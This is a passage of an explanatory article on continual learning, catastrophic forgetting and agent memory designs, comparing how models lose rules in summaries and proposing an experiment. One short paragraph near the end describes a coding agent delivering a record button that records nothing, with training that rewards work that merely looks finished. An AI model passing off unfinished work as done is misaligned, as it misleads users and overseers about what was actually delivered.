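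According to O'Neill, Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, tests a new version of its Composer model on an internal benchmark every five hours and deploys it only if it has improved. Updating a model for a single company or task is harder. After hundreds of small updates with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, the model begins to lose general abilities it had learned earlier. In machine learning, "catastrophic forgetting" usually refers to this loss rather than to the ignored instructions in HORIZON. The same loss occurs with on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's corrections to its own output. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so the model forgets less but also gains little new knowledge.

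Millidge described this as a conflict between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to retain what was already learned. A model that trains indefinitely from the same starting point eventually stops improving, so developers still train new models from scratch. The three expected the interval between new versions to shrink from months to weeks, days and finally hours, at which point they would consider continual learning solved.

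Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and Khurram Javed argue that the world is far too complex for any agent to learn in advance, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned. They have founded a company to build such agents, so they also have a commercial reason to be confident.

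These remarks are about learning in general, not about which memory system works best on one long task. To compare memory systems, an experimenter could run four versions of one model from the same saved position in a game with a changed map. The first would have ordinary notes, the second a searchable log of everything, and the third a very long context, while the fourth would update its weights after each session. Each version would get the same amount of computing power.

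The experimenter would then test facts and skills separately. For facts, the agent might have to recall, after 10,000 steps, which switch opens which door. For skills, it might have to recognise a switch on a new floor after seeing ten others. If only the version with weight updates got better at recognising switches, that would support Patel's saxophone argument. If the version with the searchable log did just as well on both tests, fixed weights would matter much less than he thinks.

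### The kind of failure and its rate

The architecture can make a kind of failure possible without determining how often it occurs. For example, the harness has to summarise because the model's context is limited, and instructions can be lost in the summary. How often this happens depends largely on how well the model writes summaries.

As a made-up example, suppose a run requires 100 summaries and each has a 2% chance of omitting something important. The agent will average two omissions per run. A better model with a 0.2% rate would average one every five runs. Giving the original model a context window ten times as large would have the same effect if the rate per summary stayed the same, because the run would need only ten summaries. But the rate would probably rise, since each summary would cover more material.

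Within the same design, GPT-5.3-Codex left more than five times as many rules out of its summaries as Claude Opus 4.6 did. An agent with unlimited context would never lose a rule this way, so the architecture makes the failure possible. But it doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

Other failures hardly depend on the architecture. A coding agent can have the request, the code and the test results all in its context and still deliver a record button that records nothing. A model with perfect memory could do the same if its training rewarded work that merely looked finished.

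Skills that are hard to put into words remain the best candidates for an architectural limit, but notes can sometimes help even with these. Opus 4.6's written description of a boulder switch reportedly helped it solve later puzzles until it deleted the note, and Opus 4.7 used a stored screenshot to tell a shop from a healing centre. A failure would indicate a limit if its rate stayed above zero through several generations of models in the same harness, persisted despite targeted training and better notes, and then dropped when the agent could update its weights.
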